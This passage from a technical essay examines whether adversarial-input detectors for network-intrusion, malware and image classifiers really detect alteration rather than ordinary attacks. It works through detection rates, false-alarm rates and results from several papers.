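In practice, the two models' errors are rarely independent. An unusual but harmless backup job may trigger both models, and an attack that looks like routine traffic may get past both. If the flag rates stay the same as in the example, the possible range is as follows.

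| Flagged by the detector after the classifier passed them | Benign | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors overlap as little as possible | 990 | 50 | 8 | 0.76% |
| Errors are independent | 985 | 49.5 | 8 | 0.77% |
| Errors overlap as much as possible | 495 | 40 | 8 | 1.5% |

Overlap in false alarms helps the defender because the detector then adds fewer new ones, but overlap in missed attacks reduces the number of extra attacks the detector can catch. The reduction is small here only because the detector misses just 10 ordinary attacks in total, so it must catch at least 40 of the classifier's 50 misses. If the detector also caught 95% of ordinary attacks and missed 50, it would catch 47 or 48 of the classifier's misses if the two models' errors were independent, and none if they overlapped completely. Its flag rate would be 95% in both cases. Two models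 trained on the same benign data are likely to overlap, so step 4 calls for a measurement rather than a calculation from the separate rates.

If the detector's errors are independent of the classifier's, adding the detector produces 985 new false alarms and catches 57 or 58 more attacks, or about 17 false alarms per extra attack caught. Most of these extra attacks are ordinary ones. Counting only the adversarial ones, the ratio is 123 false alarms per extra attack caught.

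Step 5 determines whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. The classifier and detector together flag about 1,480 benign inputs, or 1.5%. The classifier alone flags 0.5%, so the defender could lower its threshold until it also flags 1.5%. If the classifier then catches nearly all the ordinary attacks and eight of the adversarial ones, the detector has added only maintenance work. If the classifier catches only two of the adversarial ones, the detector provides information that the classifier lacks. The flag rates in the example can't show which is true, because they describe the classifier at a single threshold.

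### Why a test against benign inputs hides the failure

Two detectors could both flag 1% of benign inputs and 80% of adversarial attacks, while one flags 99% of ordinary attacks and the other flags 1%. The first is an attack classifier, and the second does what an adversarial-input detector is supposed to do. They could still have identical accuracy, precision, F1 and AUC on a test set of benign inputs and adversarial attacks, because that test set contains no ordinary attacks.

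Equal class sizes make the result look even better. With 1,000 benign inputs and 1,000 adversarial attacks, either detector has a precision of 98.8%, since 800 of its 810 flags are correct. In the 100,000-input example, the attack classifier's precision is 0.4%, mostly because adversarial attacks are rare. Without the ordinary attacks, its precision would be only 0.8%.

*Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) identifies a related confusion between deceptive inputs and difficult ones. In the usual experiment, a researcher alters ordinary inputs until the classifier gets each one wrong, then looks for measurable differences between the altered and unaltered groups. The classifier gets every altered input wrong but very few of the unaltered ones, so a detector can succeed by recognising inputs that are difficult for the classifier,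 whether or not anyone altered them. Echauz and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure an intention to deceive from the input, any more than whether its maker was left-handed.

They claim more than the evidence shows, since some alterations may leave traces of their own. But their point explains why the AUC in step 4 is the most informative number in the procedure. This AUC compares adversarial attacks with ordinary attacks that the classifier also misclassified, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result.

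### What recent evaluations report

The table covers six papers from 2025 and 2026. Two of them are about speech and images, where the data have no harmful class, so the question about ordinary attacks does not apply in the same way.

| Paper | Training data | Negatives in the test | Separate flag rate for ordinary attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannou and colleagues (2026) | Benign traffic | Benign traffic | No, the data contain no ordinary attacks |
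| Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) | Unaltered traffic | "Clean" windows | No |
| Alatawi (2026) | Benign traffic, ordinary attacks and adversarial attacks | Benign traffic and ordinary attacks, as two classes | The classes are separate, so the test can measure it |
| Zaro (2026) | Benign traffic, for two of the models | Benign traffic | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Unmanipulated speech | Unmanipulated speech | Does not arise |
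| Yousefi and Debroy (2026) | Unmanipulated image data | Unmanipulated image data, with and without noise | Does not arise |

Zaro's paper reports the missing number, but its models were standalone intrusion detectors rather than adversarial-input detectors added as a second layer.

The number matters most for the result in the first row. *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors trained only on benign traffic and recommended one called WGAN-GP. It is a type of generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce fake data while a second network, the critic, learns to score how real each sample looks. After training, the critic serves as the detector and flags any flow that scores below the 5th percentile of benign scores. The paper reports that it caught 96.9% of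 adversarial attacks on average, and between 92.5% and 99% for each of four attackers.

The data came from DReLAB, a public collection of benign traffic, ordinary botnet traffic, and botnet traffic that learning programs had altered to evade detection. The researchers kept the benign and altered flows but left out the ordinary botnet flows, which would have supplied the missing flag rate. They labelled the altered flows "malicious" and trained the base classifiers to recognise them. Their own attackers then altered these flows a second time, until the classifiers classified them as benign.

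This arrangement can roughly substitute for the missing test. The classifiers caught practically all of the once-altered flows, so those flows can be treated as ordinary attacks here. WGAN-GP flagged 96.9% of the twice-altered flows and 99% of a held-out adversarial set, which appears to consist of once-altered flows. If so, WGAN-GP flagged the attacks that the classifiers already caught at least as often as those that evaded them, which is the redundant pattern in step 2.

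The attackers also had little reason to avoid the detector. They earned a 5-point bonus for fooling the classifier and lost only about 1 point when the detector flagged them. An attempt ended in success once the classifier passed the flow, even if the detector had flagged it. The 96.9% is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has to get past both.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 4%, or 40,000 false alerts for every million benign flows. It calls that far too many for human review and suggests a threshold that would cut the number to about 1,000, but doesn't give a detection rate at that threshold. The 4% may actually be the share of flags that were wrong. The four detectors have listed false-positive rates of 4%, 6%, 19% and 22%, and precisions of 96%, 94%, 81% and 78%. Each pair adds up to exactly 100%, as it would if the "false-positive rate" were the share of wrong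 flags. Also, the autoencoder's threshold was set at the 95th percentile of benign errors, so it should have flagged about 5% of benign flows, not the listed 19%.

Ioannou and colleagues measured what their detector, WGAN-GP, contributed by retraining the classifier on successful evasions with and without the detector selecting them. The detector changed the final F1 score by less than 0.0001 against every attacker. This is weak evidence that the detector is redundant, because the scores were already above 0.999 and had almost no room to rise.

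In the second row, Bunzel and Siwakoti's residual detector flagged only two of 39,058 "clean" windows, but here too it is unclear what "clean" means. They describe the result as a rate on benign traffic, yet they also report clean scores for a spoofing attack. If many of the clean windows are unaltered attacks, the result is strong evidence that the detector responds to alteration, but if nearly all are benign, it could be responding to either alteration or attacks.

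Alatawi shows that the fuller test is practical. The model has to choose among three labels on a test set of 1,036,823 benign flows, 230,879 ordinary attacks and 205,224 adversarial ones. The main score combines balanced accuracy (the average share of each class that the model labels correctly), an F1 score and the attackers' success rate. The score was 0.98, and the attackers succeeded 3% of the time. These figures imply a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95, so the model labelled at least 85% of each class correctly and called at most 15% of ordinary attacks adversarial. But the model trained on examples of all three classes, and its adversarial examples were made with the same eight alteration methods as those in the test, so the result does not show that benign data alone would have been enough. The alterations also changed the recorded features directly, and some may not correspond to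 traffic that a real attacker could send.

### What a defender without attacks can test

A defender who has only benign data can measure each model's false-positive rate and how many false alarms the two models share. In the 100,000-input example, the classifier flags 495 benign inputs and the detector flags 990. If their errors were independent, both would flag about five of the same benign inputs. If they shared 400, the two models would be responding to much the same features, and the defender should expect them to tend to miss the same attacks. This overlap is only a warning sign, because two models can flag the same unusual benign inputs and still miss different attacks.

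The defender can also alter benign inputs as an attacker would alter malicious ones, for example by shifting packet times or running a harmless program through a tool that disguises malware. Kozák and Jureček's adapted tools show that disguising harmless programs this way is feasible. If the detector flags altered and unaltered benign inputs equally often, it does not respond to that alteration when the rest of the input is benign. A higher flag rate on the altered inputs is harder to interpret, because the alteration may only have made them unusual, as an ordinary attack would be.

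A defender can carry out all five steps using public attack recordings or attack tools run in a laboratory, though the results apply only to those attacks. A defender with no attacks from any source can't meaningfully carry out steps 2 to 5, and by the exchange argument, no amount of benign data will make up for that lack. Until someone runs those steps, it is more accurate to call the inputs the detector flags "unusual" than "adversarial".

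### Whether a working detector should become part of the classifier

A detector that passes the test arguably shouldn't remain separate from the classifier. Echauz and colleagues argue that anyone who could recognise the inputs a classifier gets wrong would have used that ability to improve the classifier in the first place.

In security, combining the detector with the base classifier is almost trivial. If the classifier labels an input benign and the detector labels it adversarial, the two labels together imply that the input is malicious. The rule "block the input if either model flags it" is therefore already a classifier, and it is better than the original if the detector's extra catches are worth its false alarms. The defender can use that rule directly or train one model to imitate it. The exception is a benign file that someone has altered to look malicious, which should be unblocked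 if the detector flags it.

Image classifiers are harder to improve in this way, because knowing that someone altered a picture of a bird doesn't reveal that it was a bird. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the information is there anyway. Suppose a detector copes with every change up to size 2, in the sense that it either labels the altered input correctly or rejects it. Now take an input that an attacker has changed by at most 1:

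1. If the detector accepts the input, use its label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search everything within distance 1 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

The unaltered original lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input and the detector accepts it, so a search within that distance always finds an accepted input. That input lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, where every input the detector accepts has the correct label. A detector that withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$, without more training data. The definition counts rejecting an unaltered input as an error, so a benign-only detector that rejects 99% of ordinary attacks would not qualify.

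Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. Of 14 image detectors, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% under changes of up to 2.9 on a standard set of small photographs. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims were too high mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already retested ten detection methods and found that many failed even against attackers who did not know about them. Tramèr's check needs false-positive and false-negative rates at a stated threshold, so papers that gave only an AUC could not be checked.

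A detector that runs in a millisecond may be worth keeping even if an equivalent single classifier exists in theory, because the search in the theorem's second step is far too slow for a neural network. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much the input can change, and an attacker who can append any amount of data to a program has no obvious limit.

A calculation by Echauz and colleagues shows how adding a detector can reduce accuracy. They take a classifier that makes the best possible use of its score and is right 93% of the time. They add the best detector of difficult inputs that the same score allows, and reverse the classifier's decision whenever the detector fires. Accuracy falls to 79% because the detector fires on inputs near the decision boundary, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes but is still right about three times in four. This result counts against detectors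 that only reprocess the classifier's score, but not against those that use information the classifier ignores. Sending flagged inputs to an analyst also does less damage than reversing the decision.

Ioannou and colleagues use the detector's findings to retrain the classifier. They add successful evasions to the training data as malicious examples and adopt the new version only if its F1 score improves without too many extra false positives. The retrained classifiers score above 0.999 on the original test set, but their scores there had never dropped. A second round, in which a new attacker trained against the retrained classifier, gives better evidence. The new attacker needed 1,200 practice episodes instead of 500 and lowered the F1 score to 0.31 instead of zero. The retraining helped, but the classifier still missed most of the new attacks or raised many false alarms. The attacker had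 also switched to smaller changes, which were harder for the detector to flag.

One reply to the case for absorbing the detector is that the two verdicts may require different actions. A security team may block an ordinary attack automatically but investigate an adversarial one, because it suggests that someone has been studying their defences. A single "malicious" label would lose that distinction. This is a good reason to keep the verdicts separate, but only if the detector passes step 3. In the worked example, the team would open more than 1,000 investigations to find eight adversarial attacks.

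Ownership is a stronger reason to use a separate detector. A company that buys its classifier from a vendor may be unable to retrain the model or adjust its threshold, but it can still put its own detector behind the product. In that case, Step 5 compares the detector with an option the company doesn't have, so a detector that fails the step may still be the best option available.

Other classifiers are hard to retrain because they run on many devices, or because every new version needs testing before release. Meskini and colleagues give this as a reason to use feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions on an input and on a simplified copy of it, and so leaves the model unchanged. As a compromise during a sustained wave of attacks, Echauz and colleagues propose leaving the trained network unchanged and adding a small layer that reinterprets its output score, using recent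 estimates of how benign and malicious inputs score. In their test on a malware classifier, an attacker had appended data to files until the classifier gave wrong answers with high confidence, and the added layer recovered part of the lost performance. However, the layer needs correct labels for recent inputs, which can take from less than a second to several days to arrive.

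## Adding examples of ordinary attacks

The most direct remedy is to add ordinary attacks to the reference data, the examples that define what the detector treats as expected. The defender can then flag inputs that lie far from both the benign examples and the ordinary attacks, as the rule with two centres does in the earlier worked example. The defender can also flag inputs that resemble ordinary attacks but that the base classifier labels benign, a test that comes from research on images.

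### Comparing an input with each class

Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, call their method Anomaly Detection of Attacks, or ADA. They reason that an attacker who makes only small changes to a picture of a 3 can get the classifier to call it an 8, but the altered picture will be an odd-looking 8 that still looks a lot like a 3. ADA therefore checks whether an input is too atypical of the class the classifier chose and too typical of some other class.

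1. Run the unmanipulated training images through the classifier and record the output $z$ of one of its inner layers.
2. Fit a separate density $f(z \mid c)$ to the outputs for each class $c$.
3. For a new input, take the predicted class $c^*$ and find the other class $\hat{c}$ under which $z$ has the highest density.
4. Rescale the two densities so that they add up to 1, and call the result $P$. Do the same with the classifier's own probabilities for the two classes, and call that $Q$.
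5. Flag the input if $P$ and $Q$ disagree by more than a threshold.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D = P_{c^*} \ln \frac{P_{c^*}}{Q_{c^*}} + P_{\hat{c}} \ln \frac{P_{\hat{c}}}{Q_{\hat{c}}}.$$

In a security system with two classes, the numbers might look like this.

| Input | $P$ (benign, malicious) | $Q$ (benign, malicious) | $D$ |
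|---|---|---|---|
| Benign input, passed | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Ordinary attack, blocked | 0.001, 0.999 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Adversarial attack, passed | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.01 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary attack, missed | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.01 | 3.8 |

$D$ is high when the densities indicate one class and the classifier predicts the other. It is as low for an ordinary attack that the classifier blocks as for a benign input, whereas a benign-only anomaly score is higher for the attack.

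Without malicious examples, there is no density $f(z \mid \text{malicious})$, so the detector can't test whether an input is too typical of another class. With only the benign class left, $P$ and $Q$ each consist of a single probability equal to 1, and $D = \ln 1 = 0$ for every input. The defender can still flag inputs with a low benign density, but that is the one-class detector again. Using a uniform density for the malicious class doesn't help much, because among inputs that the classifier passes with the same confidence, $D$ then depends only on how unlike benign data they are.

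The last row of the table shows a limit that remains even with good data. An ordinary attack that the classifier misses can get the same score as an adversarial one, because $D$ measures disagreement about the class, whatever caused it. Catching both is useful to a defender who wants to stop attacks, but a flag only indicates that an input was probably misclassified, not that it was altered.

$D$ also depends on the classifier making mistakes that the densities don't share. If the classifier's probabilities in the earlier worked example came from the same two curves as the densities, $D$ would be zero everywhere and ADA would miss every adversarial attack, while the rule with two centres catches them all.

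### The results on images

The 2017 experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The negatives in the test were unaltered images of every class, including the classes that the altered images came from. Many security papers lack this comparison between altered and unaltered images of the same class.

The best versions of ADA reached an AUC of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change that fools the classifier, was harder to detect. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.91, and ADA caught 81% of the altered images at a false-positive rate of 12%. The best comparable earlier detector, which was trained on altered images, caught 81% at a false-positive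 rate of 28%.

We can judge how much of this came from looking at a second class because Miller and colleagues compared their basic version with an earlier detector that uses only the density of the predicted class. Both detectors used the same kind of density estimate and the same layer.

| Test | Predicted class only (AUC) | Predicted class and one other (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.975 | 0.970 |
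| MNIST, noise in training and test images | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| MNIST, noise in test images only | 0.783 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.827 | 0.829 |

The second class helped a great deal when harmless noise had also made the unmanipulated images atypical, but hardly at all otherwise. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from other refinements. The AUC rose to 0.876 after taking the highest score over several layers and using a better density model for one of them. It rose to 0.924 after also accounting for uncertainty about the original class and giving more weight to confusions that the classifier rarely makes without an attack.

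ADA also flagged 15.9% of the unmanipulated images that the classifier got wrong, compared with 8.5% of unmanipulated images overall. These misclassified images correspond to the missed ordinary attack in the table above.

These figures all come from attackers who ignored the detector. When an attacker knew both models and the false-positive rate was set at 14%, up to a quarter of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection. That attacker changed one pixel value at a time and kept the changes that helped, so a better search might well have succeeded more often.

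ADA needs enough examples of each class to estimate the class's density and how often the classifier confuses it with each other class. In a later review, Miller and colleagues applied ADA to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images of each as CIFAR-10. They had to drop the weighting by confusion because they couldn't estimate it reliably, though the AUC stayed above 0.9. A security team with a few dozen examples of each attack family would have the same trouble estimating even the densities.

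### Ordinary anomalies in an industrial system

Results on sensor and network data are much less encouraging. In 2025 Meskini and colleagues tested several kinds of detector on two industrial datasets, using reference data that included ordinary anomalies.

One dataset contains the electric-vehicle charging records described earlier, with six features such as the energy delivered, the fee and the length of the session. The other comes from a small testbed that imitates a chip-making clean room. It has 11 features, including temperature, humidity and gas readings, and its anomalies are events such as overheating or poor air quality. A detector trained on benign data labeled this second dataset, so the "anomalous" records are the ones that detector flagged, and many real attacks might be missing from them.

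They trained six base classifiers on each dataset: four built from decision trees (CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest) and two neural networks. The attacker had the data but couldn't see the classifiers, so the attacker trained a small neural network, altered records to make it misclassify them, and hoped the six classifiers would misclassify them too. The four attack methods (MIFGSM, PGD, TIM and DIM) all follow the gradient of the attacker's network, which is the direction in which a small change to a record most affects the network's output. The attacks altered only continuous features and kept every value within its valid range.

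The table gives the share of anomalies that each classifier detected under MIFGSM. The attack's size is the largest change it may make to any one feature.

| Classifier | Charging: unaltered | Size 0.31 | Size 0.91 | Clean room: unaltered | Size 0.31 | Size 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92% | 69% | 51% | 98% | 85% | 75% |
| LightGBM | 89% | 66% | 49% | 96% | 85% | 68% |
| Random forest | 91% | 68% | 49% | 96% | 84% | 66% |
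| XGBoost | 91% | 68% | 51% | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Smaller neural network (MLP) | 93% | 78% | 60% | 58% | 56% | 49% |
| Deeper neural network (DNN) | 73% | 60% | 50% | 48% | 47% | 48% |

PGD and TIM had similar effects. DIM, which applies random transformations to the input while searching for a change, was much weaker on the charging data. CatBoost still detected 80% of anomalies there, even with the largest changes. The deeper network's results on the clean-room data barely changed, but it had already been missing half the anomalies.

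The paper's separate "attack success rate" understates the attack's effect. For CatBoost on the charging data, it rises only to 7.6%, although the detection rates imply that the classifier missed about 49% of the anomalies. The paper's formula should also give about 49%. The 7.6% appears to come from dividing the missed anomalies by all records instead of by the anomalies alone.

Meskini and colleagues then tried to detect the altered records. Each range below covers all four attacks, and also all six classifiers where the detector depends on the base classifier.

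| Detector | What it learned from or compared | F1, charging | F1, clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Unmanipulated normal and anomalous records | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.40 to 0.42 |
| Generative adversarial network | Unmanipulated normal and anomalous records | 0.35 to 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Input transformations | The classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the record | 0.08 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.79 |
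| MANDA | The classifier's verdict and the record's position among the training data | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Neural network | Unmanipulated and adversarial records | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.66 |
| CatBoost | Unmanipulated and adversarial records | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.99 |

The isolation forest was given examples of ordinary attacks as well as benign data, and it still did badly. This is probably partly because an isolation forest takes no labels, so it treats normal and anomalous records as one pool. The anomalies in the charging data are random changes to normal records, which scatter them widely, so a slightly altered anomaly has plenty of neighbours. Adding the ordinary attacks therefore stopped both them and the adversarial attacks from looking unusual.

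The generative adversarial network has a similar problem. It flags records that it reconstructs badly, and its score uses neither the record's class nor the classifier's prediction. ADA, by contrast, uses a separate density for each class and checks whether the classifier's prediction is consistent with those densities.

MANDA, which other researchers designed for network intrusion detection, is the closest of these detectors to ADA. It uses logistic regression to combine two scores. The first measures whether the classifier's prediction fits the record's position among the training data, and the second measures how much the classifier's confidence varies under small changes to the record. On the clean-room data, MANDA scored between 0.42 and 0.57 with the two neural networks and no more than 0.23 with any of the tree-based classifiers. The first score alone did slightly better, reaching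 0.64 with the deeper network. Those two networks were also by far the worst classifiers, so MANDA may have been detecting their ordinary mistakes as well as the attacks. A class-conditional comparison therefore doesn't guarantee success either.

The input transformations, which include feature squeezing, were the least predictable. On the clean-room data, rounding each feature to 16 levels gave an F1 of 0.79 with XGBoost and 0.14 with the random forest. On the charging data, smoothing each feature over a few seconds gave the best result, 0.52, and most results were below 0.25. Feeding the simplified records to the classifiers didn't make them more robust, and usually made them much worse.

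CatBoost did well because it learned from adversarial examples, which is a bigger requirement than having ordinary attacks. After training on MIFGSM and TIM, it reached an F1 on the charging data of 0.93 against PGD and 0.95 against DIM, neither of which it had seen. It took less than a ten-thousandth of a second per record. But the four attacks are closely related, and the study left out attacks that don't use gradients. The review by Miller and colleagues describes detectors of altered images that learned from known attacks and did poorly against others.

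CatBoost may also have learned to detect inconsistent values, which is simpler than telling adversarial anomalies from ordinary ones. The attacks kept each value within its own range, but the paper doesn't describe any step that kept the values consistent with each other. A tree-based model could easily spot a charging record whose fee no longer matches the energy delivered, but a careful attacker could correct the mismatch.

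### Checking the class balance before comparing F1 scores

An F1 score of 0.33 sounds like a detector that is right a third of the time, but it can mean many things. If a share $p$ of the test records are adversarial, a detector that flags every record has an F1 of

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

With 20% adversarial records, that is 0.33. With 50%, it is 0.67.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 records are adversarial. A detector that flags all 1,000 is useless, while one that flags only 40, all of them adversarial, has no false positives. Yet both have an F1 of 0.33. The isolation forest could resemble either one, and its three flag rates would show which.

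Meskini and colleagues don't give the share of adversarial records in the detector tests, but we can work out an upper limit from their other results. They report an accuracy of about 0.84 for one of the rounding methods, so it got 16% of records wrong. Given that error rate, its F1 of at most about 0.2 on the charging data means that the adversarial records it caught made up no more than about 2% of the test. Even if every error was a missed adversarial record, the adversarial share was at most 18%, and flagging everything would give an F1 of at most 0.31. If the isolation forest was tested on the same mixture, its F1 of 0.33 on the charging data is very little better than flagging everything.

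CatBoost's scores pass this check, because flagging every record would reach an F1 of 0.93 only if 87% of the test records were adversarial. The neural network's F1 of 0.62 to 0.66 on the clean-room data is harder to interpret, because flagging every record would score as well if about half the test records were adversarial.

Another problem is that the tests probably counted every altered record as adversarial, including the many that the base classifiers still caught. This would explain why the results for the isolation forest, the generative network, CatBoost and the neural network aren't broken down by base classifier. The paper also doesn't separately report how often the detectors flagged unaltered anomalies, though CatBoost probably flagged few of them, given its high scores.

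### Random data in place of attacks

A defender with no examples of attacks might make some up. The simplest way is to use random inputs as the attack class, like the artificial background in Steinwart and colleagues' framework. Doing this amounts to assuming that attacks are spread evenly.

Uddin, Aryal and colleagues (2024), in *usfAD Based Effective Unknown Attack Detection Focused IDS Framework*, tested the idea on ten public intrusion datasets. They trained a random forest to separate normal traffic from attacks, left some types of attack out of the training data, and added as many random points as there were normal records. On the NSL-KDD dataset, with three of the four attack types left out of training, the random points raised the share of attacks detected from 32% to 59% when the forest used only the two most informative features, but made essentially no difference when it used all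 the features.

The number of features explains much of this. Suppose benign traffic fills half the range of each feature. With two features, a quarter of all random points land inside the benign region and many more land close to it, so the model has to learn where the region ends. With 40 features, the chance of landing inside is about one in a trillion. The random points are then so far from the benign data that a very loose boundary can separate the two, and real attacks can fall on the benign side. Random points may also be too easy to recognise. Fields such as the protocol become columns of zeros and ones, so a random value such as 0.37 in one of them shows that the point is fake.

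Better random points would not be enough for an adversarial-input detector. If the defender labels them adversarial, the result is another one-class detector. If the defender labels them ordinary attacks, they cover the whole space, so the detector has nothing left to flag. The random points also don't depend on the distribution of real ordinary attacks, so the exchange argument still applies.

Random negatives have worked better with images. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that can hide a person from a camera's object detector. It marks the neurons in the network's first layer whose activity exceeds a threshold, then records how many there are and how they cluster. It repeats this for a series of thresholds, and a small neural network classifies the resulting curves. The standard version trains on curves from clean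 and patched images. The other version replaces the curves from patched images with random ones.

The table shows accuracy with 50 thresholds and one patch per person. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | INRIA photographs of people | Pascal VOC photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images and real patches | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| Clean images and random curves | 98.6% | 84.9% |
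| Clean images and random curves, tested on a more natural-looking patch | 91.8% | 62.4% |

On the first dataset, training on random curves worked as well as training on real attacks. I suspect this is mostly because of the choice of features. Byrd Victorica and colleagues chose them after comparing clean and patched images and seeing that the curves had different shapes, so the detector's design already used knowledge of the attack before any training. The method was weaker on the second dataset, and against the natural-looking patch it was not far above chance. These images also have no harmful class, so the experiment can't show whether random negatives help separate adversarial attacks from ordinary ones.

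### Attacks made in a laboratory

Running real attack tools on a test network gives much better examples than random numbers do. This method relies on the laboratory attacks resembling later ones, both in type and in how they look on the defender's own network.

The random forest, when trained on every type of attack in the test and using all the features, had an accuracy of 99.5% on NSL-KDD and 95.1% on another dataset, UNSW-NB15. The benign-only method that Uddin and colleagues recommend, usfAD, had 95.9% and 82.2%. Real examples clearly helped when the attacks were familiar. But with two features on NSL-KDD, the forest's detection rate fell from 83% to 32% when three of the four attack types were missing from its training data.

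An attack classifier will often miss an unfamiliar ordinary attack, whereas an adversarial-input detector can mistake it for an altered input. In the worked example, a new family of ordinary attacks might appear around −6, where there were none before. The base classifier would pass them all because it calls everything below 3 benign. The rule with two centres would flag nearly all of them because they are far from both the benign centre at 0 and the attack centre at 6. The flags would be useful because these attacks would otherwise have got in. But nobody altered them, and an analyst who believed the flags would start looking for an attacker who had studied the classifier.

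ADA can fail in the opposite direction, because its $P$ depends only on the ratio of the two densities and not on their size. An input at −6 is very unlikely under the benign density but far less likely still under the attack density, so $P$ assigns nearly all the probability to "benign". The classifier also labels the input benign, so $D$ is close to zero and the attack passes both models. A defender can catch such inputs by also flagging any input whose density is too low under both models, but this again flags ordinary attacks that are simply new.

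A defender can measure this weakness in advance by removing one family of ordinary attacks from the reference data, retraining the detector and recording how often it flags that family. If it flags the removed family about as often as it flags adversarial attacks, it is responding more to whether an input is unfamiliar than to whether it was altered. Repeating the test for each family shows how often the detector might wrongly report a new kind of attack as altered.

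### Sorting anomalies after the detector has flagged them

The last substitute is to start with a detector trained only on benign data and have analysts label the inputs it flags. This requires no attack examples at the outset, because analysts find them among the flagged inputs.

A master's thesis by van de Werken (2025), *Reducing uninteresting anomalies*, develops this approach. Its main example is a model that looks for cancerous liver cells and keeps flagging stray blood cells, which are abnormal in a liver sample but of no interest to the doctor. The user marks such cases as uninteresting. An algorithm called SMOTE-NC then generates more cases like them, mainly by interpolating between similar examples, and the anomaly detector retrains with the marked and generated cases as regular data.

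The thesis tested four standard anomaly detectors on one medical and one cybersecurity dataset. About 50 labelled cases were enough for good results. Without the generated cases, uninteresting cases had to make up a substantial part of the training data, which can mean thousands of examples. At best, the retrained models accepted roughly 90% of uninteresting cases as regular while catching most of the interesting ones. The method worked only when the interesting and uninteresting anomalies were clearly different.

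A security team could mark ordinary attacks as uninteresting and leave adversarial ones as the anomalies to report. These would be harder to separate than blood cells and cancerous liver cells, which look nothing alike, because an adversarial attack starts out as an ordinary attack and may change very little. Some adversarial attacks could closely resemble the generated examples, and the retrained detector would then learn to ignore them too. The analysts would also have to recognise altered attacks, because if they marked one as ordinary, the retrained detector would miss others like it.

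The earlier example with 100,000 inputs shows how little the team might gain. The detector there flags 990 benign inputs, 990 ordinary attacks and 8 adversarial inputs. If retraining removed 90% of the flagged ordinary attacks and affected nothing else, 99 would remain. Discarding everything the base classifier already blocks would leave at most 50, without any labelling. Analysts would quickly collect 50 ordinary attacks to train on, but at 8 per 100,000, collecting 50 adversarial inputs would take about 625,000 inputs. Analysts would also have to check more than 12,000 other inputs that the detector flagged.

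## Detecting the alteration itself

The other remedy is to look for signs that someone has altered the input, regardless of how unusual it is. A useful sign appears in adversarial attacks but not in benign inputs or ordinary attacks. By the exchange argument, the defender can't identify such signs from benign data alone. They have to start from an assumption about how attackers alter their inputs, and the detector works only while that assumption holds.

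In an unusually clean example, Zaro altered the recorded features of attack flows directly, without touching any packets. The recording tool calculates some of these features from others. Bytes per second, for instance, is total bytes divided by duration. Eight such identities held for every unaltered flow in the test, as they must for anything the tool measures, harmful or not. After the alterations, a typical identity failed in 74% to 93% of flows. A detector that only checked the arithmetic would catch most of these altered attacks without flagging any benign traffic or unaltered attacks.

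But the attacker can remove this sign by recalculating the dependent features after every step. When Zaro did this, the attacks worked about as well as before. Under the largest changes, one neural network detected 20.7% of attacks with the correction and 18.7% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. An attacker who changes real packets doesn't need the correction, because the tool calculates the features from whatever packets arrive. The broken arithmetic appears only in experiments that edit features directly, and a detector trained on such experiments may learn to recognize little besides that arithmetic.

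### Error concentrated in the features an attacker can change

Bunzel and Siwakoti's residual detector checks for reconstruction error in the part of the input that the attacker is expected to alter. It relies on the packet images described at the start, which come from *PANDA* (Swain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The encoding is reversible, so an attacker can alter the image with methods developed for photographs and then turn it back into packets. PANDA's changes always fall in the image's 32 timing columns, so the defender knows where to look.

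Let $x$ be the image and $\hat{x}$ the base classifier's reconstruction of it. The detector adds up the error in each column and computes the share that falls in the timing columns:

$$e_j = \sum_{i=1}^{235} |x_{ij} - \hat{x}_{ij}|, \qquad S = \frac{e_1 + \dots + e_{32}}{e_1 + \dots + e_{235}}.$$

The detector flags the window if $S$ is at least 0.160. The timing columns make up 13.6% of the image, so an error spread evenly over all the columns would give an $S$ of 0.136, just below the threshold. An ordinary attack that the autoencoder rebuilds badly everywhere would have a high anomaly score but an unremarkable $S$. The detector could therefore tell altered attacks from ordinary ones, as long as attackers alter the timing and ordinary attacks are not unusual mainly in their timing.

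The tests used port scans, service detection (finding which programs answer on a device's ports) and ARP spoofing (posing as another device on the local network). The detector caught 99.7% of 39,058 adversarial windows and flagged two of 39,058 clean ones. On cameras, $S$ averaged about 0.037 for clean windows and reached about 0.32 for altered ones. For spoofing, the two values were much closer, at 0.12 and 0.19.

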